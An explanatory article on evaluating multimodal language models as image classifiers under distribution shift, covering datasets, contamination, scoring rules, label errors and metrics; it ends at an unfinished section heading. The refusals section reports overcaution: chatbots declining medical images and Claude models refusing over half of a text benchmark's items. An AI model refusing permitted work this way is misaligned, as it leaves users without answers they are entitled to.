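# Multimodal Language Models as Image Classifiers under Distribution Shift

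## What does it mean for a language model to classify an unfamiliar image?

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a set of named categories, such as "dog" or "horse" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a tissue sample. Traditionally, people build a classifier by collecting labelled pictures and training a model on them. A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text, so a user can instead show it a picture and ask what is in it. Users can apply models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen-VL and the open-source LLaVA to a new task in this way without training anything.

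A model's accuracy depends partly on how closely the images resemble its training data. Snapshots of dogs are common on the web, while night-time pictures from cameras strapped to trees and images of stained tissue slides from hospital laboratories are much rarer. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data. It occurs in wildlife surveys, satellite mapping and medical diagnosis.

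The two main alternatives to multimodal language models for this task are contrastive encoders and fine-tuned specialists. A contrastive encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP, compares the image with a short text for each class. A fine-tuned specialist is trained on labelled or curated images from the field where it will be used.

### How each kind of model picks a class

A multimodal language model usually has three parts, as Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, set out. A visual encoder turns the picture into features, which are lists of numbers. A connector, or projector, converts those features into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted picture and the user's question as one sequence, and writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a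 time. The probability of a whole response *y* to a query *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the query and on the tokens before it:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{l} P_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make the desired responses more probable. The formula has no term for classes, so any list of classes comes from the user's prompt. In *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a seven-class test in which they asked GPT-4V "What is in this image?", listed the seven names, and requested a choice, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a reason. The model can still give an answer that is not on the list, which complicates the scoring.

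A contrastive encoder has no such freedom. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training on captioned pictures pulls the vector of each image towards the vector of its own caption and away from the others. To classify, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a dog". The model then picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. With $f_I$ for the image encoder, $f_T$ for the text encoder and $t_c$ for the phrase of class *c*, the choice is:

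$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \frac{f_I(x) \cdot f_T(t_c)}{\lVert f_I(x) \rVert \, \lVert f_T(t_c) \rVert}$$

The fraction is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Adding a class only requires writing a new phrase for it.

The fine-tuned specialist ends in a classification head, a small network that maps the image's features to one probability for each of *C* classes. Labelled images train it through the cross-entropy loss, which Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, write in essentially this form:

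$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} y_i \log p_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the loss falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The head never uses the class names. "Tumour" could be replaced with "class 1", because the labelled examples determine what the label means. The other two kinds of model have to get the meaning from the words, at least when they work zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples of the task in either task-specific training or the prompt. This difference matters when a zero-shot model fails.

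### What can change between training and test

Let *x* be an image and *y* its label. In the broadest sense there is a distribution shift whenever the joint distribution of images and labels differs between training and test:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x, y)$$

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts taken from real applications, give this more structure. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is a group of images that share a source, such as one hospital or one camera. Each domain *d* has its own distribution $P_d$ and a weight $q_d$, so that

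$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

A shift is then a change in the domain weights. If the test hospital supplied no training images, its training weight was zero and the model has to generalise to a new domain. If the same hospitals appear in the training and test data in different proportions, the model can perform well on average but poorly on a hospital that was scarce in training. Some problems involve both kinds of shift. For example, satellite test images may come from later years than the training data and also from regions with few training images.

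Several things can differ from one domain to another, and they call for different remedies:

- The appearance of the images can change while the right label for any given image stays the same. A guitar in a photograph and a guitar in a pencil sketch are both guitars. The technical name is covariate shift.
- The frequency of the labels can change while each class looks as it did before. Suppose a model learns from X-rays of which one in twenty shows pneumonia, and then goes to a ward where half of them do. Its sense of how likely pneumonia is will be wrong, and it will probably miss cases.
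- A correlation that helped in training can mislead in the test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a standard example, Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits fall into two classes and are red or blue. The digit's correlation with the label is always 0.75, while the colour's is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 depending on the domain. A model trained only where it is 0.9 does best by relying on colour, and then fails where it is 0.1.

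A multimodal language model can face distribution shift in its text input as well as its images. Oh and colleagues distinguish visual shifts, text shifts and joint shifts. They created text shifts by translating the questions into languages such as Korean, Hindi and Greek. In tests of two versions of LLaVA, larger visual or text shifts were associated with worse answers, and joint shifts produced the worst answers. The tests used open-ended questions rather than classification, but a class list in unusual or technical wording is a text shift in the same sense.

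### The datasets that recur

Researchers in this field often use nine public datasets. PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and TerraIncognita belong to DomainBed, the test suite that *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced. WILDS includes versions of iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17. Han and colleagues tested GPT-4V on all seven and on two medical collections, HAM10000 and NIH-Chest. The last column below gives the accuracy of a uniform random guess, which is one divided by the number of classes.

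| Dataset | Task | Classes | What changes between domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Animals and objects | 7 | Style: art, cartoon, photo, sketch | 14.3% |
| Office-Home | Everyday objects | 65 | Style: art, clip art, product picture, real-world photo | 1.5% |
| DomainNet | Objects and creatures | 345 | Style: clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, photo, sketch | 0.3% |
| TerraIncognita | Animals in camera-trap photographs | 10 | Camera location (4) | 10% |
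| iWildCam | Species in camera-trap photographs | 182 | Camera (323) | 0.5% |
| fMoW | Land use in satellite images | 62 | Year (16) and world region (5) | 1.6% |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in patches of lymph-node tissue | 2 | Hospital (5) | 50% |
| HAM10000 | Type of skin lesion | 7 | Source of the images (4) | 14.3% |
| NIH-Chest | Lung disease on X-rays | 15 | Direction of the X-ray beam (2) | 6.7% |

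The collections differ greatly in size. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), a paper on training methods for such shifts, lists 9,991 images for PACS and 586,575 for DomainNet. Sources disagree about the number of classes and domains in iWildCam. Han and colleagues list 323 classes and 206 domains, whereas WILDS counts 323 cameras and *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) gives 182 species. The table uses the figures of 323 cameras and 182 species. For NIH-Chest, Han and colleagues give the hospital as the domain, but Zhou and colleagues split their results by whether the X-ray beam passed from back to front or from front to back.

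### Unfamiliar compared with what?

All of these definitions assume that someone can inspect the training data. This is easy for a specialist model trained on data from four hospitals and tested on a fifth, but much harder for large general models. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025), a study of methods for detecting training data, points out that the details of the training data are undisclosed for many vision-language models, including OpenAI's CLIP. A sketch from PACS is certainly new to a specialist trained only on photographs, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it is new to GPT-4V.

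Older benchmarks often made a test unfamiliar by adding classes that were absent from training. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this no longer works, because a model trained on loosely captioned web pictures has no finite list of classes from which a class could be missing.

Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring shift from the instruction-tuning data, the examples that teach a model to answer questions about pictures. This is feasible for LLaVA, whose instruction data are public. It also changes what counts as unfamiliar, because a picture can be unlike anything in the instruction data and still have been common in the much larger pretraining data.

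Zhou and colleagues define the shift as the gap between the pretraining data and the test data. They cannot measure that gap, so as a proxy they compare a model's zero-shot accuracy with random guessing. They reason that a model should do only slightly better than chance on a kind of image that pretraining covered poorly, so they take a score close to chance as a sign of substantial shift. They ran four models on eleven public datasets and picked out four medical ones: Camelyon17, HAM10000, NIH-Chest and COVID, a set of chest images classed as normal, ordinary pneumonia or COVID-19.

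The proxy is easy to apply and works on closed models, but using it means inferring a cause from an effect that could have other causes. It is only as reliable as the assumption that no other cause reduces accuracy to chance and that only generalisation keeps accuracy above chance.

### What a low score can mean

"Close to chance" has no fixed meaning. In the larger of the two random samples that Han and colleagues drew, GPT-4V in late 2023 scored 34.1% on HAM10000, about 20 points above chance. On fMoW, which is not among the four flagged datasets, it scored 23.8%, about 22 points above chance. The proxy therefore barely separates these two datasets, though it separates Camelyon17 (51.3%, where chance is 50%) much more clearly.

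Even a score at chance is ambiguous. On Camelyon17, the four models that Han and colleagues compared all scored between 49.7% and 53.2%. They also ran the models on 180 images that CLIP had misclassified. LLaVA classified 5 of them correctly, while GPT-4V and Gemini were correct on every image they answered (157 and 176, respectively). The simplest explanation is that each model gave nearly the same answer to every image, with CLIP and LLaVA choosing one label and GPT-4V and Gemini the other. A model might do this because tissue slides are unfamiliar to it, but the pattern fits equally well with a model that falls back on a default answer because the question or the labels gave it no useful information.

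Uninformative labels can produce chance scores. Han and colleagues included two sets of molecular diagrams with the classes "active" and "inactive", which referred to the compound's activity in a biological test. GPT-4V scored 48.8% and 51.4%. One response stated that a chemical structure has no active or inactive state "in the context of physical motion or activity". The model had misread the label, so the score is weak evidence about whether such diagrams were in its training data. A specialist model would not have had this problem, since it learns what "active" means from examples.

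The task may also just be hard. One check comes from Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on labelled images from some domains of each dataset and tested it on others. The fine-tuned model beat the zero-shot score by 32.4 points on Camelyon17 and by 12.3 on HAM10000, so the information is evidently in those images and the zero-shot model failed to use it. On NIH-Chest, where Gemini's zero-shot accuracy was 13.3%, the fine-tuned model did 1.5 points worse, and on COVID it did 5.3 points worse. Since a model trained on the same kind of image did no better, a low score on these two datasets is weak evidence that the general model lacked exposure to such images. NIH-Chest is an awkward test in any case, because it has 15 options and an X-ray can show several diseases at once.

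Finally, a kind of image can be plentiful in pretraining and still be poorly learned. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, took CLIP-based models fine-tuned on some domains of the DomainBed datasets and tested them on the others. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. The similarity between the two pictures predicted accuracy only weakly. The cosine similarity between the test image and its correct class name, measured before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was almost zero where this similarity was low and close to perfect where it was high. On this evidence, a near-random score is a sign that the model has not connected the images with their class names. The score does not show why, so Han and colleagues go too far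 when they suggest that average medical scores mean the images were missing from training.

### What a high score can mean

Errors in the other direction are at least as likely. CLIP, LLaVA, GPT-4V and Gemini all scored above 96% on PACS in the larger sample, and Han and colleagues suspect that such images were in the pretraining data. The general problem is test-set contamination, the presence of test material in training data. Its two forms have quite different effects.

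Sample contamination means that the test images themselves, or near copies of them, were in the training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested how much this matters by removing from CLIP's training set the images most similar to the test sets. The retrained models lost little accuracy, so contamination did not seem to be the main source of CLIP's performance.

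Domain contamination means that training included other images of the same kind, for instance different sketches in a similar style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that after the earlier clean-up, at least 6.4% of the training set, around 11 million images, were still "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. So they trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images that their filter had classed as natural, and compared it with a CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size from the same web collection.

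On natural test images the two models scored about the same, at 36.9% and 37.6%. On rendition test sets, which included five of the six DomainNet styles, the model trained without renditions scored 22.0% and the other 40.7%. Replacing 13 million of the first model's natural training images with renditions raised its score to 40.5%. Nearly half of the accuracy on drawings and paintings thus came from training on other drawings and paintings. These were small models built for the experiment, and no one can repeat the experiment on GPT-4V or Gemini. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a high score on PACS or DomainNet as proof that a web-trained model copes with unfamiliar styles, because it probably saw those styles in training.

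It is difficult to find out directly whether a model trained on a test set. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) searched three public training sets for the images of three popular question-answering benchmarks. In the worst case, 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a close match, and for 33.13% the caption of a training image also revealed the answer. Searching for images may not be enough, because *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) also counts text-only pretraining data as a source of contamination.

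A close match also doesn't always mean that a model trained on the test image, particularly in medicine. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared test images with 1.85 million figures from open-access medical papers. In SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match among those figures, but only 4.2% did with a stricter image encoder. The team looked at the 20 images that met the strict criterion and found that the matches showed the same type of scan from the same angle but different patients, because medical scans look alike. Two of their four detection methods also flagged BLIP-2, an older general model that could not plausibly have trained on this material, and the team advises against using either method alone.

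Some researchers now try to build deliberately unfamiliar tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that blur and noise, the classic ways of making a picture hard to classify, are common in web images and so no longer count as a shift for web-trained models. They designed six artificial distortions instead, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They too use difficulty as a proxy for shift, but they add two checks that do not depend on accuracy. First, they searched LAION for images resembling the older distortions and found them easily. Second, they measured the distance between LAION's image features and those of each test set, which was about 70 for the new distortions and about 40 for the old.

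OODBench provides weaker evidence that its images are unfamiliar to closed models. Lin and colleagues check the training data of open models for overlap with their test, but for closed models they infer the shift from the fall in accuracy, which for GPT-4o was 26% on the hardest images. They had chosen those images because CLIP and BLIP-2 matched them poorly to their labels, so GPT-4o's accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat whatever its training data. The feature distances in LAION-C are better evidence, but Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and for those two models LAION is only a stand-in for undisclosed training data.

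## How is accuracy measured when the model answers in words?

A contrastive encoder or a fine-tuned specialist always returns a class from its list, so researchers can score it by counting matches with the labels. A multimodal language model returns text. If the label is "Norway spruce" and the model writes "a conifer", researchers have to decide whether the answer is right, and they have done so in different ways. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, a successor of LLaVA, was 43.4% with one prompt and scoring rule and 62.0% with another on the same photographs.

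### Three kinds of test

In an open-world test, the prompt lists no classes. For *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) asked models "What type of object is in this image?" and let them answer freely. This is close to everyday use, but a good answer may differ from the label because it is a synonym or a broader or narrower term.

A closed-world test lists every class and tells the model to choose one. This resembles the task of a contrastive encoder, which also works from a full list. But long lists have not always fit in a language model's input. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that naming all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled web photographs, took more than 10,000 tokens, while some models of the time could read fewer than 4,096. The model may also ignore the instruction and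 give an answer that isn't on the list.

In a multiple-choice test, the model sees the right class and a few wrong ones, known as distractors, and answers with a letter. This makes scoring trivial, but whoever writes the options must know the right answer, so the test has no counterpart in real use. An ecologist with an unlabelled photograph can't narrow 182 species down to four that are sure to include the right one. Chance accuracy is also higher, at 25% with four options compared with 0.1% with the full ImageNet list.

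### Turning an answer into a class

The simplest scoring rule is text inclusion, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the label. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, and *Fine-R1* (2026) still reports it for open-world tests. Conti and colleagues point out that it wrongly rejects "labrador" when the label is "labrador dog" and wrongly accepts "trash can" when the label is "can". A looser version, in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), finds the listed class name that best matches the answer, ignoring punctuation, capitals and length. This helps with wordy answers but still doesn't match synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch".

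A second language model can also judge whether the answer fits the label. It can recognise synonyms, but it may accept answers that are too vague. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes giving partial credit by placing both the answer and the label on a tree of categories. If the label is "Norway spruce", the answer "conifer" scores well on precision because a Norway spruce is a conifer, but less well on recall because the answer leaves out the species.

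A third method assigns every answer to the class with the most similar name. A text encoder converts the answer and each class name into vectors, and the method picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the answer's. Contrastive encoders classify images the same way, but with an image vector in place of the answer's vector. The text-matching method always picks a class from the list, even when the model answers "I don't know".

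The last method does without a written answer. It computes how probable the model finds each class name, given the image and the question, and picks the most probable one. Most names consist of several tokens, so the score of a class is usually a sum over the tokens of its name:

$$s(c) = \sum_{l} \log P_\theta(c_l \mid x, c_{<l})$$

Here $c_l$ is the *l*-th token of the name. Each extra token lowers the sum, which puts long names at a disadvantage. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that penalty, but it can favour long names whose later tokens are easy to guess from the earlier ones. The difference matters a great deal on a test of 196 car models, where the names are long. Zhang and colleagues measured BLIP-2, an older open model, at 0.0% when it wrote its own answers, 48.8% with the sum and 1.2% with the average. They then corrected the average for names that the model finds likely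 without seeing any picture, by combining two probabilities:

$$t \, P(c \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) + (1 - t) \, P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

With *t* above 1, the second term counts against such names. The corrected score was 69.2%. Probability scoring never gives an answer outside the list, but it needs the model's probabilities, which users of closed models may not have. Kisel and colleagues also say that scoring 1,000 classes takes 1,000 times as long as writing one answer.

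### The dispute over whether these models can classify

These choices led to a disagreement between researchers. Zhang and colleagues scored answers by text inclusion and concluded that multimodal language models classify far worse than CLIP. Liu and colleagues replied that newer models had caught up. In their multiple-choice test with 26 options, Qwen2-VL averaged 95.0% on four general datasets, compared with 93.0% for CLIP and 95.1% for SigLIP.

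But the test was too easy to settle the matter. CLIP scored 96.3% on ImageNet with 26 options, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured a CLIP model of the same type at 74.8% with the full list. When every good model is close to 100%, we can learn little from the remaining gaps. Qwen2-VL did better than its predecessors on harder material, averaging 91.2% on six sets of birds, flowers, cars and similar classes, compared with 47.1% for LLaVA-1.5.

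Conti and colleagues took the dispute to the open world, with 13 open models and ten datasets. They scored every answer in four ways: text inclusion, a verdict from the small language model Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarity between the whole answer and the label, and "concept similarity", which is the similarity between the label *y* and the closest part *p* of the answer *a*, with *g* for the text encoder:

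$$\text{CS} = \max_{p \in \text{split}(a)} \cos\big(g(p), g(y)\big)$$

On two datasets of common objects and places, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 46.4% by text inclusion and 78.7% when Llama judged the same answers. CLIP, which had the list of classes, scored 76.4%, so the scoring method determined whether Qwen2-VL was 30 points behind CLIP or slightly ahead of it.

The judge can accept answers that are correct but too generic. On cars and aircraft, LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 0.0% by text inclusion and 76.7% by the judge, compared with 51.7% for CLIP. Yet its concept similarity was the lowest of all 13 models, apparently because it gave answers like "car", which are useless to someone who wants the make and year. Conti and colleagues therefore combined the judge with concept similarity. They counted an accepted answer as specific if its concept similarity was above 0.6 and as generic otherwise, and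 divided rejected answers in the same way. They admit that the threshold is arbitrary.

Some of the vagueness came from the prompt. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an "object" made an average of 12.5% of the generic answers specific, but adding "Be specific" made every model worse. Having only one label per image was also a problem. When the team ran an automatic tagging model on the images, 30% to 60% of the answers in the "wrong and generic" group closely matched another of the image's tags, so the model being tested had probably named a different object in the image.

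Three datasets, covering textures, human actions and satellite scenes, are the part of the study closest to distribution shift. The best score on them was 46.8% when the judge graded the answers, while SigLIP, given the class list, reached 61.7%. For 72.1% of the satellite images, fewer than 30% of the models were right.

Conti and colleagues conclude that the language models still trail closed-world contrastive encoders by a large margin. The comparison is a little unfair, since CLIP and SigLIP were given the list of classes and the language models were not. Without a list, CLIP has to retrieve captions from a database, and the language models outperformed such methods in 11 of 16 combinations of metric and dataset group. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Conti, object in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* that zero-shot comparisons overlook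 what these models can learn from examples in the prompt.

### The same photographs under different protocols

Kisel and colleagues ran open-world and closed-world tests on 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes, and multiple-choice tests on a random sample of 625 photographs, one per class. They tested five multimodal models, which were GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3.5 and PaliGemma 2. They left out GPT-5 because of problems with its interface, so the tested models are well behind those of late 2026.

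ImageNet is also not a benchmark for distribution shift, because it consists of ordinary web photographs and some of the competing classifiers had trained on its training set. The study is therefore evidence about how to measure accuracy but doesn't show how robust any of the models is to unfamiliar images.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's original labels. "Exact" means the answer had to match a class name, ignoring capitalization. "Nearest" means a text encoder assigned the answer to the most similar class name. In the closed-world test, this affects only answers that are not on the list. PaliGemma 2 is missing because it could not process the full list.

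| Model | Closed-world, exact | Closed-world, nearest | Open-world, nearest | Out-of-list answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

InternVL3.5 ranks second in the first column and last in the open-world test. LLaVA-OneVision scores 21 points lower than InternVL3.5 in the first column but 3 points higher in the open-world test. Half of LLaVA-OneVision's improvement comes from recovering answers that weren't on the list, and the other half comes only when the list is removed, probably because the model performs poorly with a prompt of 1,000 names. It did even worse when it had to answer with a class number instead of a name, scoring 7.7% on a sample of 625 images.

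Many out-of-list answers are reasonable. Roughly a third of those from GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision consisted of words from a class name, such as a shortened form. Others named something that ImageNet has no class for, such as GPT-4o's answer "seagull". The nearest-name rule assigned 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's out-of-list answers and 34% of GPT-4o's to a correct class. The exact rule counts all out-of-list answers as errors, so it doesn't distinguish failing to recognise an object from failing to follow an instruction. Both failures may be equally serious for a user whose software expects a name from the list.

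GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 still scored about 5 points lower without the list, so Kisel and colleagues go too far when they blame the lower open-world scores only on poor mapping. Mapping does matter, though. Qwen3-VL's open-world score ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% depending on the text encoder and on whether the team compared bare class names or phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The team chose the best encoder for each model by its accuracy on the test images, which will have raised the scores slightly.

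### Easy options and helpful neighbours

With four options and random distractors, GPT-4o was right on 99.6% of the 625 sampled images. Its accuracy was 95.9% when the distractors were classes with similar names, according to the language model BERT, and 90.7% when they were classes that a strong ImageNet classifier tends to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 classes as options, it was 74.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision, the corresponding figures were 99.3%, 88.6%, 79.9% and 42.6%. The two models were 32 points apart with all 1,000 classes but only 0.3 points apart with random distractors.

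Liu and colleagues reported that distractors with similar names lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by only 2.3 points. But objects with similar names don't always look alike. For "lens cap", the distractors chosen using BERT included "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to tell apart from a lens cap in a photograph.

The 99.6% score also shows that an easy multiple-choice test can't be used to find errors in its own answer key. Human annotators had replaced the original label on 55 of the 625 images, but GPT-4o picked the original label nearly every time because the other options fit the picture even less.

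Researchers often put several images into one request to save money, which can also change the measured accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one image per request to 27.2% with ten, while that of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL barely changed. But when all ten images in a request came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give the whole batch one label. Many datasets store each class in its own folder, so a script that reads the folders in order could accidentally inflate the score.

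### Refusals and failed queries

Models rarely decline to answer when shown everyday photographs. GPT-4o declined on about 100 of the 31,250 images. Some chatbots decline much more often on medical images. *An Exploratory Study* tested four chatbots on 16 urological images in May 2025. Gemini declined all 16 and Copilot declined 4, while ChatGPT and Grok answered every time.

Suppose a researcher submits *N* images, the model answers *A* of them, and *K* answers are correct. Accuracy on answered images is *K*/*A*, and accuracy on all images is *K*/*N*. The two are related by the share of images answered, or coverage:

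$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{K}{A} \times \frac{A}{N}$$

*Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* reports that GPT-4V identified the type of scan in 221 out of 221 images, an accuracy of 100%. The researchers had submitted 230 images and dropped the nine without an answer, so the accuracy on all images was 96.1%. Counting all images also lowers the accuracy for identifying the part of the body from 87.1% to 82.2%. Dropping unanswered images can distort results more if a model declines mainly the hard cases, because it is then scored on an easier set of images than its competitors. Han and colleagues had a related problem in their shift tests, where failed queries left GPT-4V with fewer scored images than CLIP and LLaVA.

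*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and technical errors as wrong, so that no model can gain by skipping difficult items. *GlobeBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark, also counts refusals as wrong. All 3,696 refusals there came from four Claude models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5, which together refused more than half of the items they received.

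Counting refusals as errors is right for measuring how often a user gets a correct answer. It is less suitable for measuring what a model can recognise, and it treats a cautious "I can't tell from this image" the same as a confident wrong diagnosis. Reporting coverage (the share of images the model answers) alongside accuracy with and without refusals would let readers choose the measure they need. The reason for a refusal also matters. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates refusals that point to missing evidence in the image from other refusals, and it marks answers that decline and then offer a guess. A rule that looks only for refusal phrases would discard those guesses.

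### Errors in the labels

Every score so far depends on the labels being right. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel all 31,250 images, allowing several labels per image, and found that 37.9% showed objects from more than one ImageNet class. In 9.5%, the original label was not among the new ones, and a further 4.3% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. The new scoring accepts any of an image's labels and treats near-identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", as the same.

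The next table compares the two sets of labels. For the multimodal models, it uses the higher of the open-world and closed-world test scores.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | Multimodal language model | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Multimodal language model | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | Multimodal language model | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 68.7% | 76.7% |
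| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| DINOv3 with a text encoder | Compares image with class names | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| SigLIP | Contrastive encoder | 82.4% | 86.5% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Contrastive encoder | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbours | Vote of 11 similar training images | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Trained on ImageNet labels | 85.3% | 86.5% |
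| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |

The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7. The models trained on ImageNet's labels gain almost nothing, probably because they had also learned its labelling habits, such as which of two objects in a picture usually gets the label. A general model has no way to predict those habits. On the single-label images where the new label contradicts the old one, InternVL3.5 scored highest at 39.0%, and EVA-02 scored 26.8%. That subset is bound to be hard for EVA-02, because it consists of images where ImageNet's habits lead to the wrong answer.

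One scoring rule counts the 1,345 images without any valid label as correct for every model, which adds 4.3 points to each new score. Without those images, GPT-4o scores 81.6% and EVA-02 scores 89.6%, a gap of 8.0 points, so the main finding still holds.

The new labels aren't perfect either. The annotators could see the 20 classes that existing models ranked most likely, which may have influenced them. In a second round, they rechecked images where the new label contradicted the original and GPT-4o disagreed with the new one. In about half of these cases, they either switched to GPT-4o's answer or added it to the labels. Errors in the original labels explain a good part of the gap between multimodal models and specialists on ImageNet, but even with corrected labels, the best of the five multimodal models still scored below every contrastive encoder in the table.

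### Four kinds of weasel

The relabelling left out most wild animals, which non-experts cannot reliably tell apart. The team supplemented it with expert labels for 159 images from four classes of the weasel family: weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret. The original label was right for only 70.4% of them. Nearly all the images labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, showed pet ferrets, so the class is called "domestic ferret" in the expert version.

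Measured against the expert labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, passing EVA-02, which rose from 73.6% to 80.5%. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored higher than both, at 91.8%. The other multimodal models scored much lower, with 61.0% for InternVL3.5, 50.9% for Qwen3-VL and 28.9% for LLaVA-OneVision.

GPT-4o classified six more images correctly than EVA-02. It identified all the weasels and domestic ferrets and 95% of the minks, but only 18% of the polecats. EVA-02 identified all the weasels and minks, 82% of the polecats and 60% of the domestic ferrets. GPT-4o has the higher overall accuracy because domestic ferrets make up 65 of the 159 images. If each class counts equally, EVA-02 is more accurate, at 85.5% to GPT-4o's 78.2%.

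### Average accuracy, macro-F1 and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all images that the model gets right, so common classes and large domains dominate it. Researchers who study distribution shift also often use two other measures.

Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight. For one class, let TP be the number of its images that the model labels correctly, FN the number that it misses, and FP the number of other images that it wrongly puts in the class. Then

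$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever domain the model handles worst, for example one camera or one region.

Suppose a river camera takes 80 pictures, all of deer, and a forest camera takes 10 of deer and 10 of lynx. Model A labels every deer correctly but labels nine of the ten lynx as deer. Model B labels nine of the ten lynx correctly but labels ten of the river deer and two of the forest deer as lynx.

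| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91% | 87% |
| F1 for deer | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| F1 for lynx | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy at the river | 100% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy in the forest | 55% | 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 55% | 85% |

Model A has higher average accuracy but is clearly worse on the other two measures. Someone counting deer might still prefer it, but someone looking for lynx would not.

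In the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues choose a measure to suit each task. For the camera-trap dataset iWildCam, they use macro-F1 because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor. For the satellite dataset fMoW, they use accuracy in the region where the model performs worst, because the dataset has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tissue patches with and without tumour, so average accuracy is enough.

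In macro-F1, an answer outside the class list counts as a false negative for the true class but not as a false positive for any other class. A model that gives such answers can therefore get a higher macro-F1 than one that makes the same number of errors within the list.

Both measures also become noisy when a class or group has very few images. A species with two test images counts as much toward macro-F1 as one with two thousand. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), a paper on training for distribution shift, notes that some iWildCam test locations have only a handful of images, so a single mistake can decide the worst-location score. It instead reports the average over locations with at least 50 images, which is less noisy but excludes the locations with the least data.

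## What did the broad comparisons across shift benchmarks find?

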